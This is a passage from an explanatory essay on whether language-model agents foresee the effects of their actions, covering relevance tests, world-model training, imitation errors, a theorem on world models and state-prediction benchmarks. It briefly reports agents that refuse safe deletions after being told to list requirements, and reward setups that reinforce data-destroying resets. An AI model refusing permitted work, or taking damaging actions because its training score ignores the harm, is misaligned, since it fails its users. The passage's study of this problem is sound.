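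Language models may still fail as R1 did. They learn from text what matters in typical cases, but an unusual case may depend on a fact that hardly ever matters. Dennett made this complaint about scripts, the outlines of typical situations that some AI researchers of the 1970s gave their programs. The programs did well when the world matched the script, but otherwise behaved like insects following a fixed routine. Fodor called scripts and similar devices "jumped-up habits". Language models are far more flexible than those programs, so the old failures don't prove that they will fail in the same way, but those failures are a reason to test unusual cases.

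If a model doesn't mention the invoicing service, that also doesn't show that it considered the service and found it irrelevant. Finding out requires running Dennett's test with the fact about the service changed.

### A written test of relevance

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests whether a model can choose what is relevant. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including that children are playing in the square, that an apartment building could collapse at any moment and that the mimosa in the park is in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to identify which facts affect the route and suggest one. It must also revise the route to account for a closed path near the café and a later train trip to a museum.

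Thirteen models, one of them a compressed copy of another, each answered five times. GPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria worth 10 points each, including the selection of relevant information, adaptability and clarity. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. None of the open models, all small, averaged more than 28, and several scored close to zero. Oka suggests that some of the closed models may be acquiring the capacities needed to answer such problems well.

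The gap between the large models and the tiny ones is probably real, but the exact scores deserve little trust. One model graded all the answers, including its own, and Oka acknowledges that human graders still need to check its grading. The prompt includes no map, so nobody can tell whether a proposed route is good. The exercise also does the hardest part for the models by listing ten candidate facts and asking which matter. R1 would have avoided its mistake if someone had asked it whether the bomb's position was relevant. The models also only had to describe a route, so the exercise doesn't show whether a model that calls the unstable building dangerous would steer a visitor away from it.

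### Should I walk to the car wash?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash his car. The question didn't list the facts to consider. As Heejin Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. The company Opper AI then tried 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to the stated distance crowding out the unstated need to bring the car. It reproduces an answer that recommends walking and gives mobility problems as the only reason to drive.

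A model that recommends driving hasn't necessarily registered that the car must be there, because it may just favor driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore applied something very like Dennett's test. In one experiment they varied the distance $d$ from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for seven open-weight models and measured

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}),$$

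which is positive when the model prefers walking. If the need for the car settled the matter, $s$ would be negative at every distance. For comparison they measured the same quantity for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The two curves had nearly the same shape:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

with $\delta$ between −2.0 and −10.1. The need for the car thus made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, and the distance did the rest. Six of the models preferred walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash right, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away. The experiment forced an immediate answer, so it doesn't show what these models would do after reasoning in writing.

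Li and colleagues also built 100 pairs of everyday questions and gave them to ten models with their usual reasoning settings. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. For instance, replacing a couch with a lamp makes the item light enough to carry. The table shows how often five of the models and the people who checked the questions chose the more demanding option, such as driving.

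| | When the requirement applies | When it doesn't | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 86.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but in nearly a fifth of cases it acted on requirements that weren't there. It would have scored perfectly on a test that only included questions where a requirement applied. The results are still good overall, and far better than you would expect from the jokes about the car wash. The best model did slightly better than the human raters, even though the raters' scores are inflated because questions were kept based on whether the raters agreed.

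The models did worse on the original kind of question, in which some object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 chose the demanding option in only 47% of its answers to such questions. The ten models recommended driving an average of 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car. Li and colleagues tested versions available in July 2026, and stronger models released since then may well do better. A correct answer to the famous question would prove little now, because the question has circulated so widely that a model may have learned the answer.

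Telling models to think harder about requirements rarely helped. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, including one to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction reliably improved the difference between paired answers, by 4 points. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 no better at spotting real requirements and about 5 points more likely to act on absent ones. An agent affected in the same way would refuse more often to delete directories that are safe to delete, without deleting important ones any less often.

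### Irrelevant details in the prompt

If models were generally poor at judging relevance, useless information should also mislead them. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues reported that irrelevant context easily distracted the models of the time. Newer models do better, at least with small amounts, and one irrelevant detail harms their accuracy much less than one missing fact. When Li and colleagues added a useless clause, such as one about a couch's light gray fabric cover, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.3 points on average. A clause of similar length saying that the couch was far too heavy to carry helped the models that had been missing requirements, by as much as 16 points for Llama 4 Scout.

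Models may be worse at using the relevant facts when the prompt is long. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a structured reasoning instruction called STAR. With that instruction alone, the model gave the correct answer, to drive, in all 20 trials and then in all 100 further trials. With the same instruction inside a long prompt from a production system, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials for one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 for another. In the 20 trials with the second version, 7 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but 5 of those 7 did not recommend driving.

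This result comes from one question and one model, and keyword patterns scored the answers. A production prompt also contains instructions about how to answer, which may have hurt performance more than the irrelevant text did. But an agent that has made fifty tool calls works from this kind of prompt, with pages of output around the one line that names `billing.conf`. A test that adds a single sentence about a couch is weak evidence of how well the agent will handle that.

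## What training teaches a model about the effects of its actions

When somebody works at a terminal, the log contains the commands they typed and the text the computer printed in reply. A model that trains on such logs can learn to predict either one. Predicting the next command takes a policy, and predicting the reply takes a world model:

$$\underbrace{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{policy}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}_{\text{world model}}$$

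Here the history $h_t$ is the log so far, and $o_{t+1}$ is the computer's reply to the command $a_t$. An agent needs only the policy to act. How much it also learns about what its commands do depends on the logs and on which parts of them its developers train it to predict.

### One network, two predictions

A single network can learn both. As Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, the probability of a command and its reply together is the product of the two predictions:

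$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

A language model learns to predict text one token at a time. Learning to predict commands improves its policy, and learning to predict the computer's output improves its world model, without anyone having to label which is which. Manuals, forum threads and bug reports contain many commands followed by their output, as well as stories about people who deleted a folder and found that something else had stopped working. So a model has been trained on both kinds of prediction before anyone turns it into an agent. Zhu cautions that this doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

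The reply is also only a small part of what a command does. On Linux, a command that deletes `/srv/reports-old` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. A model can predict this empty reply, $o_{t+1}$, perfectly without learning anything about the invoicing service. To learn about the service, it needs a log that continues until the next restart, and has to connect the error message with a command from weeks earlier. Training on logs should therefore teach immediate, visible effects much better than delayed ones.

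### Training that skips the tool outputs

Developers usually turn a general model into an agent by training it further on logs of successful runs, a step called supervised fine-tuning. At this stage they normally exclude tool outputs from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a method for training agents that query databases, also excludes them during reinforcement learning. The model can still use the outputs in its prompt to choose its next step, but it isn't trained to predict them, because that might make it memorize the contents of particular databases. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that it makes no sense to reinforce or suppress outputs the model didn't write.

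That is sound advice for reinforcement learning, where the loss raises or lowers the probability of text according to how well an attempt went. It is less obviously right for fine-tuning, where the loss on a tool output just measures how well the model predicted it. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tried including the outputs. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\,\frac{\sum_{i \in A} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \in O} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{|A| + \lambda |O|},$$

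where $A$ is the set of tokens that the agent wrote, $O$ is the set of tokens in the tool outputs, and $x_{<i}$ is all the text before token $x_i$. The usual practice is $\lambda = 0$, while $\lambda = 1$ gives every token equal weight. They fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on 50,000 terminal logs. Tool outputs made up about 45% of the tokens.

With $\lambda = 0$, fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting terminal output. At first, weight changes that improved either its choice of commands or its predictions of their output tended to improve the other too. Within 20 of the 781 training steps, learning to choose commands no longer helped the model predict their results. An agent can therefore get better at choosing actions while getting worse at predicting their effects.

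This effect would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark right after fine-tuning, when the smaller model solved about 4.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a single attempt whether or not it had trained on the outputs. After both versions went through the same reinforcement learning, the one that had trained on outputs solved 7.2% and the other 5.6%. The larger model's results were mixed. Training on outputs lowered its single-attempt score from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%.

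Zhang, Makhija and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety, because the model kept trying a wider range of arguments and file paths. Trying more options is not the same as foreseeing their results. It is also of little use on a live server, where one success in 16 attempts does not make up for another attempt that deletes the wrong directory.

### Imitating people who know more than the agent

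Fine-tuning on logs is a form of imitation, in which the model learns to give high probability to whatever the expert did in each situation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, object that the model never learns what other actions would have led to. It also soon makes a mistake no expert would have made, which puts it in a situation the logs don't cover.

Imitation can go wrong even when the model copies the experts perfectly. Suppose a service has stopped responding, and a reset command would bring it back five minutes sooner than a careful restart by hand. On 95% of machines the reset is harmless. On the other 5% it destroys data that exist nowhere else, at a cost of \$20,000. If five minutes of an administrator's time are worth \$5, the expected value of the reset on an unknown machine is

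$$0.95 \times 5 \;-\; 0.05 \times 20{,}000 \;=\; 4.75 - 1{,}000 \;\approx\; -995.$$

The reset is worth running only if the chance of damage is below about 1 in 4,000.

Now suppose that experienced administrators know which machines are which. They reset the safe ones and restart the rest by hand, so 95% of the logs show a reset. A good imitator that can't tell the machines apart will give the reset a probability of 0.95. It is by far the likeliest action, and it loses about \$1,000 each time on average. An agent that chose by consequences would instead pick

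$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{o} p(o \mid h, a)\, U(o),$$

where $o$ now stands for the whole outcome and $U(o)$ for its value. Imitation never computes this sum.

The model's other prediction will understate the risk, because the administrators only reset safe machines and so every reset in the logs was harmless. A model that learned from those logs will predict no damage, when the real risk for this agent is 5%.

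Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this kind of mistake with a simpler case. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, but not told where the prize is, reasonably picks each box half the time. But it then predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize. In the records, the opened box always contained the prize, so the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

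The error is to treat an action the agent chose without the expert's knowledge as if the expert had chosen it. In the reset example, the hidden fact is whether the machine is safe. The experts reset every safe machine and no dangerous one, so if an expert ran the reset, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{reset}) = \frac{1 \times 0.95}{1 \times 0.95 + 0 \times 0.05} = 1.$$

If the agent ran the reset without knowing which kind of machine it was on, the reset gives no information about the machine, so the probability stays at the correct value, $P(\text{safe} \mid do(\text{reset})) = 0.95$. The notation $do$ marks an action imposed from outside.

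The same could happen when a model deletes `/srv/reports-old`. People who delete an old directory have often checked for a backup first, perhaps in another window that the log doesn't show. After issuing the command, the model may therefore assign a higher probability to a backup existing, even though nobody has checked for one.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler facing five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the others. The gambler imitates an expert who picks the best machine 60% of the time. When the gambler treated its own past choices as the expert's, it settled on a bad machine in two of three runs, apparently because each choice made that machine look better. When it treated those choices as interventions instead, it found the best machine in all three runs. These few runs on a toy problem can't show how strongly the effect occurs in current language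 models. The effect is negligible when the agent's observations reveal the hidden fact, which is a good reason to check what is on a computer before resetting it.

Training can also remedy this. The agent takes its own action, and the expert, who knows the hidden fact, then says what they would have done in the same position. The agent learns to predict the expert's answer but continues from its own action. This requires an expert throughout training. Old logs aren't enough in general, because they don't record what would have happened after the agent took a different action.

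### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself and a program scores the results. In its simplest form, training changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Bigr],$$

where $R$ is the score of the whole attempt and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely. The consequences of an action influence training through $R$, but the model never has to predict them. After training there is no $R$, and what remains is a changed tendency to act. An agent may avoid resets because they ended badly in training, without predicting anything about the reset in front of it.

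Zhu says of policies trained in a learned simulator that optimization is "amortized into the policy parameters", and the same applies here. The agent learns during training which actions turn out well, so it can act without working that out again. This often works well. A habit of checking for backups protects a server whether or not the agent thinks about why, at least while the server resembles the ones the agent trained on.

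The habits a model learns in training can only reflect harms that the score includes. If the score depends only on whether the service is running again, a reset gets full marks on all machines, including the 5% where it destroys data. Reinforcement learning will then make the reset more likely. Training environments are also usually disposable copies of a system, so deleting the wrong file there does no real harm.

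Rare damage is a problem even with a perfect score. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues used 2,392 tasks for their reinforcement learning. Suppose every one of them had involved a reset with a 1 in 4,000 chance of damage, which is about where the reset stops being worthwhile. The chance that no damage would occur in one pass through the tasks is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4000}\right)^{2392} \approx 0.55.$$

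More likely than not, an agent would finish that pass without ever having seen the reason to be careful.

### Training on the results of the model's own actions

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* combines imitation with some experience of consequences, without needing a score. At each step of an expert's log, the model proposes several other actions. The researchers run these actions and record what happens, such as an error message or a changed web page. They use the results in one of two ways.

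The first method trains the model to predict the result of each action, using the same weights that choose actions, and then trains it on the expert's actions. In the second, called self-reflection, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the result of its own and explains why the expert's was better. It then trains on that explanation followed by the expert's action. In a shopping task, for instance, the explanation might be that a \$30 shirt has the right color but exceeds the customer's \$20 budget.

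Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested three models in eight environments. Both methods beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment. The table gives success rates for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, in five of the environments.

| | Imitation only | Predicting results, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping site (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
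| Household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Customer service with tools (Tau-Bench) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| General web tasks (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Two comparisons help show where the gain comes from. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing any results, training on them cut its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. Explanations therefore helped only when they were based on what had actually happened. Training the model to prefer the expert's actions to its own, again without showing it the results, reached 53.1% before the training broke down, which is better than imitation but worse than either method that used the results.

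This kind of training should also reduce the error that Ortega and colleagues describe. In the reset example, the experts never reset a dangerous machine, but the model would probably propose doing so, and the data would then include the resulting damage. The model could learn that resets are sometimes harmful, even if it still couldn't tell which machines were dangerous.

The method needs an environment that researchers can reset after trying bad actions, such as a simulated shop, so it can't be used on a company's only billing server. It also records only the state that follows each action, so a deletion that causes a failure weeks later would look like a success. Better scores don't prove that the model predicts results when it chooses, because it may only have learned better habits.

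### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks agents built on language models have the wrong design. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and called this "a very bad way to produce an action" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His slides, *World Models* (2026), contrast two designs. The first, in which he includes agents based on language models, maps a state directly to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". The second uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and searches for one that accomplishes the task. LeCun has a commercial interest in the comparison because his company, AMI Labs, is developing agents of the second kind.

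He is right that the basic loop never requires a prediction, and that this is risky, as the reset example illustrates.

The claim that such agents can't predict outcomes is much harder to defend. The network that supplies the policy has also trained on many replies to commands, and anyone can ask it what a command will do, though the accuracy of its answers has to be measured. A reasoning model can also write out a prediction before it acts, even if this is, as LeCun says, an inefficient substitute for real reasoning.

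He told anneliesgamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of actions, but he accepted that they work well for coding and mathematics, where most of the reasoning is manipulating symbols. This is a large exception because much of what current agents do is coding or something close to it. A server's files and settings are symbols too, so it isn't clear that his argument covers an agent that deletes directories.

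### What a capable agent must contain

There is a mathematical argument that a sufficiently capable agent must learn a world model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But under that theorem, even a policy that takes the same action in every state counts as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more useful result in *General agents contain world models*.

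They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, whose rules don't change over time. The agent sees the full state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and picks its actions without randomness. A goal can consist of several subgoals in order, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but on every goal of depth up to $n$ its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Write $P$ for the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can observe how the agent acts on different goals can then compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

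$$\bigl|\hat{P} - P\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose the reset is harmless with probability 0.95, and the agent handles goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of $\delta = 0.1$. The estimate of that probability is then within about 0.03 of the true value. With $\delta = 0.5$ it is still within about 0.04, because the depth of the goals affects the error more than a moderate failure rate does.

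The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the agent might have a practice machine that it can reset repeatedly. To pursue the first goal, it presses button A and then has to get *at most* $k$ harmless results in 100 resets. To pursue the second, it presses button B and has to get *more than* $k$. The agent can't influence the results, so its best choice depends only on which count is more likely. If the true probability of a harmless result is 0.95, a perfect agent presses B for every $k$ up to 94 and A from 95 onwards. The switch at 95 gives the estimate, $95/100$, without anyone asking the agent for a prediction or looking inside the network. A less reliable agent may switch somewhat too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

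Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals, because a world model is necessary only when success depends on several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent with only immediate goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities. To reach a goal in one step, it only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If a reset is more likely to work than waiting, the agent will choose the reset, whether it works 95% of the time or 60%.

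The theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and sees its whole environment, but language agents usually choose their words at random from a distribution and see only part of their environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For an agent that acts at random, the proof needs $\delta$ below one half, because otherwise the agent could toss a coin between the two goals and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that if the agent isn't random, much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences of subgoals, and the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\log n / n$. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches similar conclusions but requires the agent to do well only on average, not on every goal.

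The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. In Cifuentes's proof, the agent does all its reasoning at the first step, when it chooses between the goals, and can then act at random until it succeeds. It may reach a goal without detecting that it has. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to reach its goal quickly.

Rare events are a more serious gap for anyone worried about damage. With the same depth of 101 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.005, five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned anything about a disaster that happens once in a thousand resets. The theorem also assumes that some route leads back from every state, which excludes irreversible actions, for which foresight matters most.

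The theorem rules out a general agent that succeeds at long tasks without learning how its environment works, and LeCun would presumably agree with that. The theorem doesn't refute him either, because he could accept all of it and reply that today's agents aren't capable enough for it to apply.

### Having a world model without consulting it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The distinction is easy to miss because "contains a world model" sounds like a description of how the agent thinks.

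A harbor might have a printed table of safe departure times that someone worked out from the tides. A patient reader could work backwards from the table to the tides, so in that sense it contains a model of them. But a captain who looks up today's departure time doesn't predict the water level and may not know what causes tides. Similarly, the procedure with the two buttons recovers the probabilities from a large number of an agent's choices, but the agent doesn't have to calculate any probabilities to make a single choice.

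Training can produce such a table. Reinforcement learning rewards good actions however the network arrives at them, and associating a situation directly with an action takes less work than predicting several outcomes and comparing them. Training a model to predict outcomes doesn't by itself ensure that it will use predictions to choose actions. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a robot system that learned to predict future video frames along with its actions. When it chose actions without predicting frames, it performed about as well as systems that did predict them. Learning to predict had apparently improved its direct associations between situations and actions, so that it no longer needed to make the predictions.

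The difference matters when conditions change. If the harbor silts up, the captain with the table leaves at the usual time and runs aground, while one who works out the depth before each departure could allow for the silt. An agent that has learned to reset hung services faces the same risk when someone starts keeping unsaved data on them. Even if it has read about the change and can say, when asked, that a reset would destroy the data, it may still reset the service, because it can answer the question from what it has learned about results but choose the command from what it has learned to do.

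## How well language models predict what an action changes

Even if an agent resets services out of habit, researchers can ask the model behind it what a reset would do. To test its answers, they describe a situation and one or more actions, then ask what is true afterwards, what is false, and whether some further action is possible. They check the answers against a simulation or the real environment, so the model gets no credit for a fluent explanation alone.

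### A question about blocks

The classic setting is Blocksworld, a table with some blocks and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. A block is *clear* if nothing is on top of it, and the hand can lift only clear blocks. Here, a block is *stable* if it is clear and on the table. At the start, a blue block and a green block are on the table, and a red block is on the blue one. The hand lifts the red block and puts it on the table.

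| | Before | After | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on blue | true | false | direct effect |
| Red is on the table | false | true | direct effect |
| Blue is clear | false | true | nothing is on it any more |
| Blue is stable | false | true | it is on the table and has become clear |
| Green is stable | true | true | nothing happened to it |
| The hand can lift blue next | no | yes | blue is clear and the hand is empty |

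Two of the blue block's properties changed although nobody touched it, and an action that had been impossible became possible. Similarly, an agent that deletes the invoicing service's settings file affects the service without acting on it directly.

Whether an effect counts as indirect depends on how the action is described. The usual description of Blocksworld lists "the block underneath becomes clear" as an effect of lifting a block, so a model can find the effect in the text. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that gives only the general rule about clear blocks, so the model must derive the effect. It also adds properties such as "stable" that depend on other derived properties, in some cases four levels deep.

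### Listing the effects and recognizing them

*ActionReasoningBench* covers eight domains from planning competitions, including blocks, trucks, satellites and warehouse hoists. Each test question involves a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions, and a logic program computed the correct answers. The table gives results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on questions without the added indirect effects. The model had to write out a complete answer to each question. Each figure comes from about 40 to 50 questions.

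| | After 1 action | After 10 | After 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All properties of one object | 88.5% | 82.0% | 67.4% |
| The complete state | 73.3% | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| Effects of one further action | 82.5% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| Which actions are possible | 27.1% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

GPT-4o was thus fairly good at identifying what had changed but poor at identifying what could be done next. The low score in the last row partly reflects strict marking, since some of its questions require a list of every possible action. All three models in the main comparison also had a weakness closer to the original frame problem. As the sequences grew longer, they got worse at reporting facts that never change in these domains, such as which locations are connected. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlooked these facts because they were never mentioned in any action.

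When the indirect effects were added, GPT-4o got none of the written answers right, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 18.4% (7 of 38). GPT-4o often left out the derived properties, although its prompt explained them. Handa and colleagues suspect that the original domains were in its training data and that it was repeating their effects from memory.

The same models did much better on true/false questions about indirect effects. After one action, GPT-4o was right 81% of the time and o1-preview 86%. After 19 actions, the figures were 57% and 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The exact percentages mean little because the samples are tiny, with about 21 true/false questions per sequence length for GPT-4o. But the gap between 81% and the zero for written answers is too large to be chance. It is partly due to the marking, which fails a written answer for omitting a single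 property. The rest is probably because a true/false question names the property to think about, much as Oka's prompt listed the facts to choose from. An agent about to delete a directory has to work out for itself which properties matter.

### One call per action

Wu and Liu's method, ProRAC, has the model work through a sequence one action at a time, so it never has to track 19 changes at once. The model first extracts the starting state from the question. For each action, one call checks whether the preconditions hold and another rewrites the state. A final call compares the question with the last state.

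This often helped a great deal. In one transport domain, DeepSeek-V3 went from 52% to 100% on true/false questions about effects, and in the warehouse domain GPT-4o went from 74% to 95% on questions about the complete state. But in a domain where a robot moves around a grid, GPT-4o fell from 80% to 53% on the complete state, perhaps because the long list of connections between locations made the questions harder. The smaller GPT-4o-mini also did worse with the method in several domains.

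Wu and Liu then read through the wrong answers and classified them. In frame errors, an object changed although the action didn't affect it, or failed to change when it should have. In the typical ramification error, as in the blocks example, the model moved the top block to the table and recorded that this block was clear, but not that the one underneath had become clear too. In qualification errors, the model failed to recognize that an action's preconditions were met, or it invented additional ones and declared a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini did this especially often. Wu and Liu give no counts, so their classification doesn't show which kind of error is most common.

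Wu and Liu also found that some of the answers in *ActionReasoningBench* are wrong. In the second step of one 19-step plan, a hoist puts down a crate that a different hoist, at another depot, has just picked up, yet the answer key lists the whole plan as possible. Wu and Liu corrected the errors they found before running their own experiments, but they couldn't check every question. A model that reasoned perfectly would therefore lose marks on the original test, and small differences between models' scores on it are not good evidence that one model reasons better than another.

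### Newer models on similar tests

These scores come from models that are two years old, and parts of the older tests were easy even then. ACPBench is a similar collection of questions about planning domains. In Wu and Liu's runs on six of its domains, GPT-4o scored 90% or 100% on every set of true/false questions about whether an action was possible or what it would change, though each set apparently had only ten questions. On multiple-choice questions about which actions were possible, its score fell to 40% in a domain about planetary rovers.

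A harder version of ACPBench, ACPBench-Hard, requires the model to write its own answers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) used the benchmark's 1,040 questions to argue that planning draws on two distinct abilities, which a single overall score would not separate. The eleven models in that study have at most 27 billion weights, so their results are a poor guide to how the strongest systems perform.

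*PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about changing states, includes much stronger models. On one set of its questions, Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning effort correctly answered 94.5% of the easy questions, 74.5% of the medium and 60.0% of the hard. Grok 4.6 fell from 90.0% on the easy questions to 51.0% on the hard ones. Several models scored almost exactly 50% on the hard questions, which suggests they were guessing between two answers. More reasoning didn't reliably help, since Claude Opus 5 got only 54.5% of the hard questions right at its highest effort setting. Newer models can therefore handle more complicated states than older ones, but they still fail when the state becomes complicated enough.

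### Predicting the reply

Software is more complicated than blocks and hoists, which follow a few rules that the prompt usually states. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict the next reply from five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld), a shopping site (WebShop) and calls to online tools (StableToolBench). A prediction counted only if it matched the real reply exactly. They tested models with no examples and with three, then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tens of thousands of recorded runs.

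| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 64.7% | 77.0% | 35.1% | 67.1% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 56.8% | 73.1% | 13.1% | 49.4% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures | 17.7% | 49.1% | 9.2% | 44.3% | 70.6% |
| Shopping site | 58.8% | 56.7% | 46.1% | 65.9% | 79.1% |
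| Online tools | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Much of GPT-5's improvement with three examples must come from seeing the wording of the environment's replies, since three examples can't have taught it that much about household objects. Without examples, it did worse on household tasks than the far weaker GPT-4o-mini, which got 45.2%. Exact matching treats "the drawer is open" and "you open the drawer" as different predictions, so the low scores in the first columns underestimate how well the models can predict what an action changes.

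The scores in the last column are impressive for such a small model, but for household tasks and science experiments the model received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent can't see, such as what is inside a closed drawer. An agent working on a company's server has no such description.

Li, Wang and colleagues also checked whether whole runs hold up. An agent carried out a task inside the trained model's simulation, and they then replayed its actions in the real environment. They report the ratio

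$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate when the agent works in the real environment}}.$$

The ratio averaged 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science experiments and 0.92 for text adventures, but only 0.67 for the shopping site, where the model couldn't predict which products a search would return. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o as the agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

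The simulator had trained on runs by GPT-4o, and its predictions were less reliable for weaker agents, which took actions that rarely appeared in those runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a simulator trained only on a small set of GPT-4o's science runs had a ratio of 0.49. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. This is a problem for using a model to predict its own mistakes, because a predictor trained mostly on competent behavior is least reliable for the actions that most need a warning.

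### Seven kinds of software

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents a broader test, built from real runs by strong agents. It has 2,170 predictions in seven domains: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real output and grades its format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. This is more sensible than exact matching, because the contents of a file the agent wrote must be right, but a timestamp or process number only has to look plausible.

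On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 57.8. A large Qwen model trained specifically to predict environments got 58.7. These are average grades, not percentages of correct predictions. With two other models as judges, the ranking was nearly the same but the scores were higher. The best result in software engineering was 68.5, compared with 37.8 in web search, where the answer depends on pages that keep changing. Factual accuracy scored lowest of the five criteria under every judge.

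A newer model made little difference. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the seven domains. It scored 55.8 on terminals and 65.9 on software engineering, compared with 53.7 and 66.3 for GPT-5.4. It predicted the format of web pages much better than their content, scoring 92.8 for format and 37.6 for factual accuracy.

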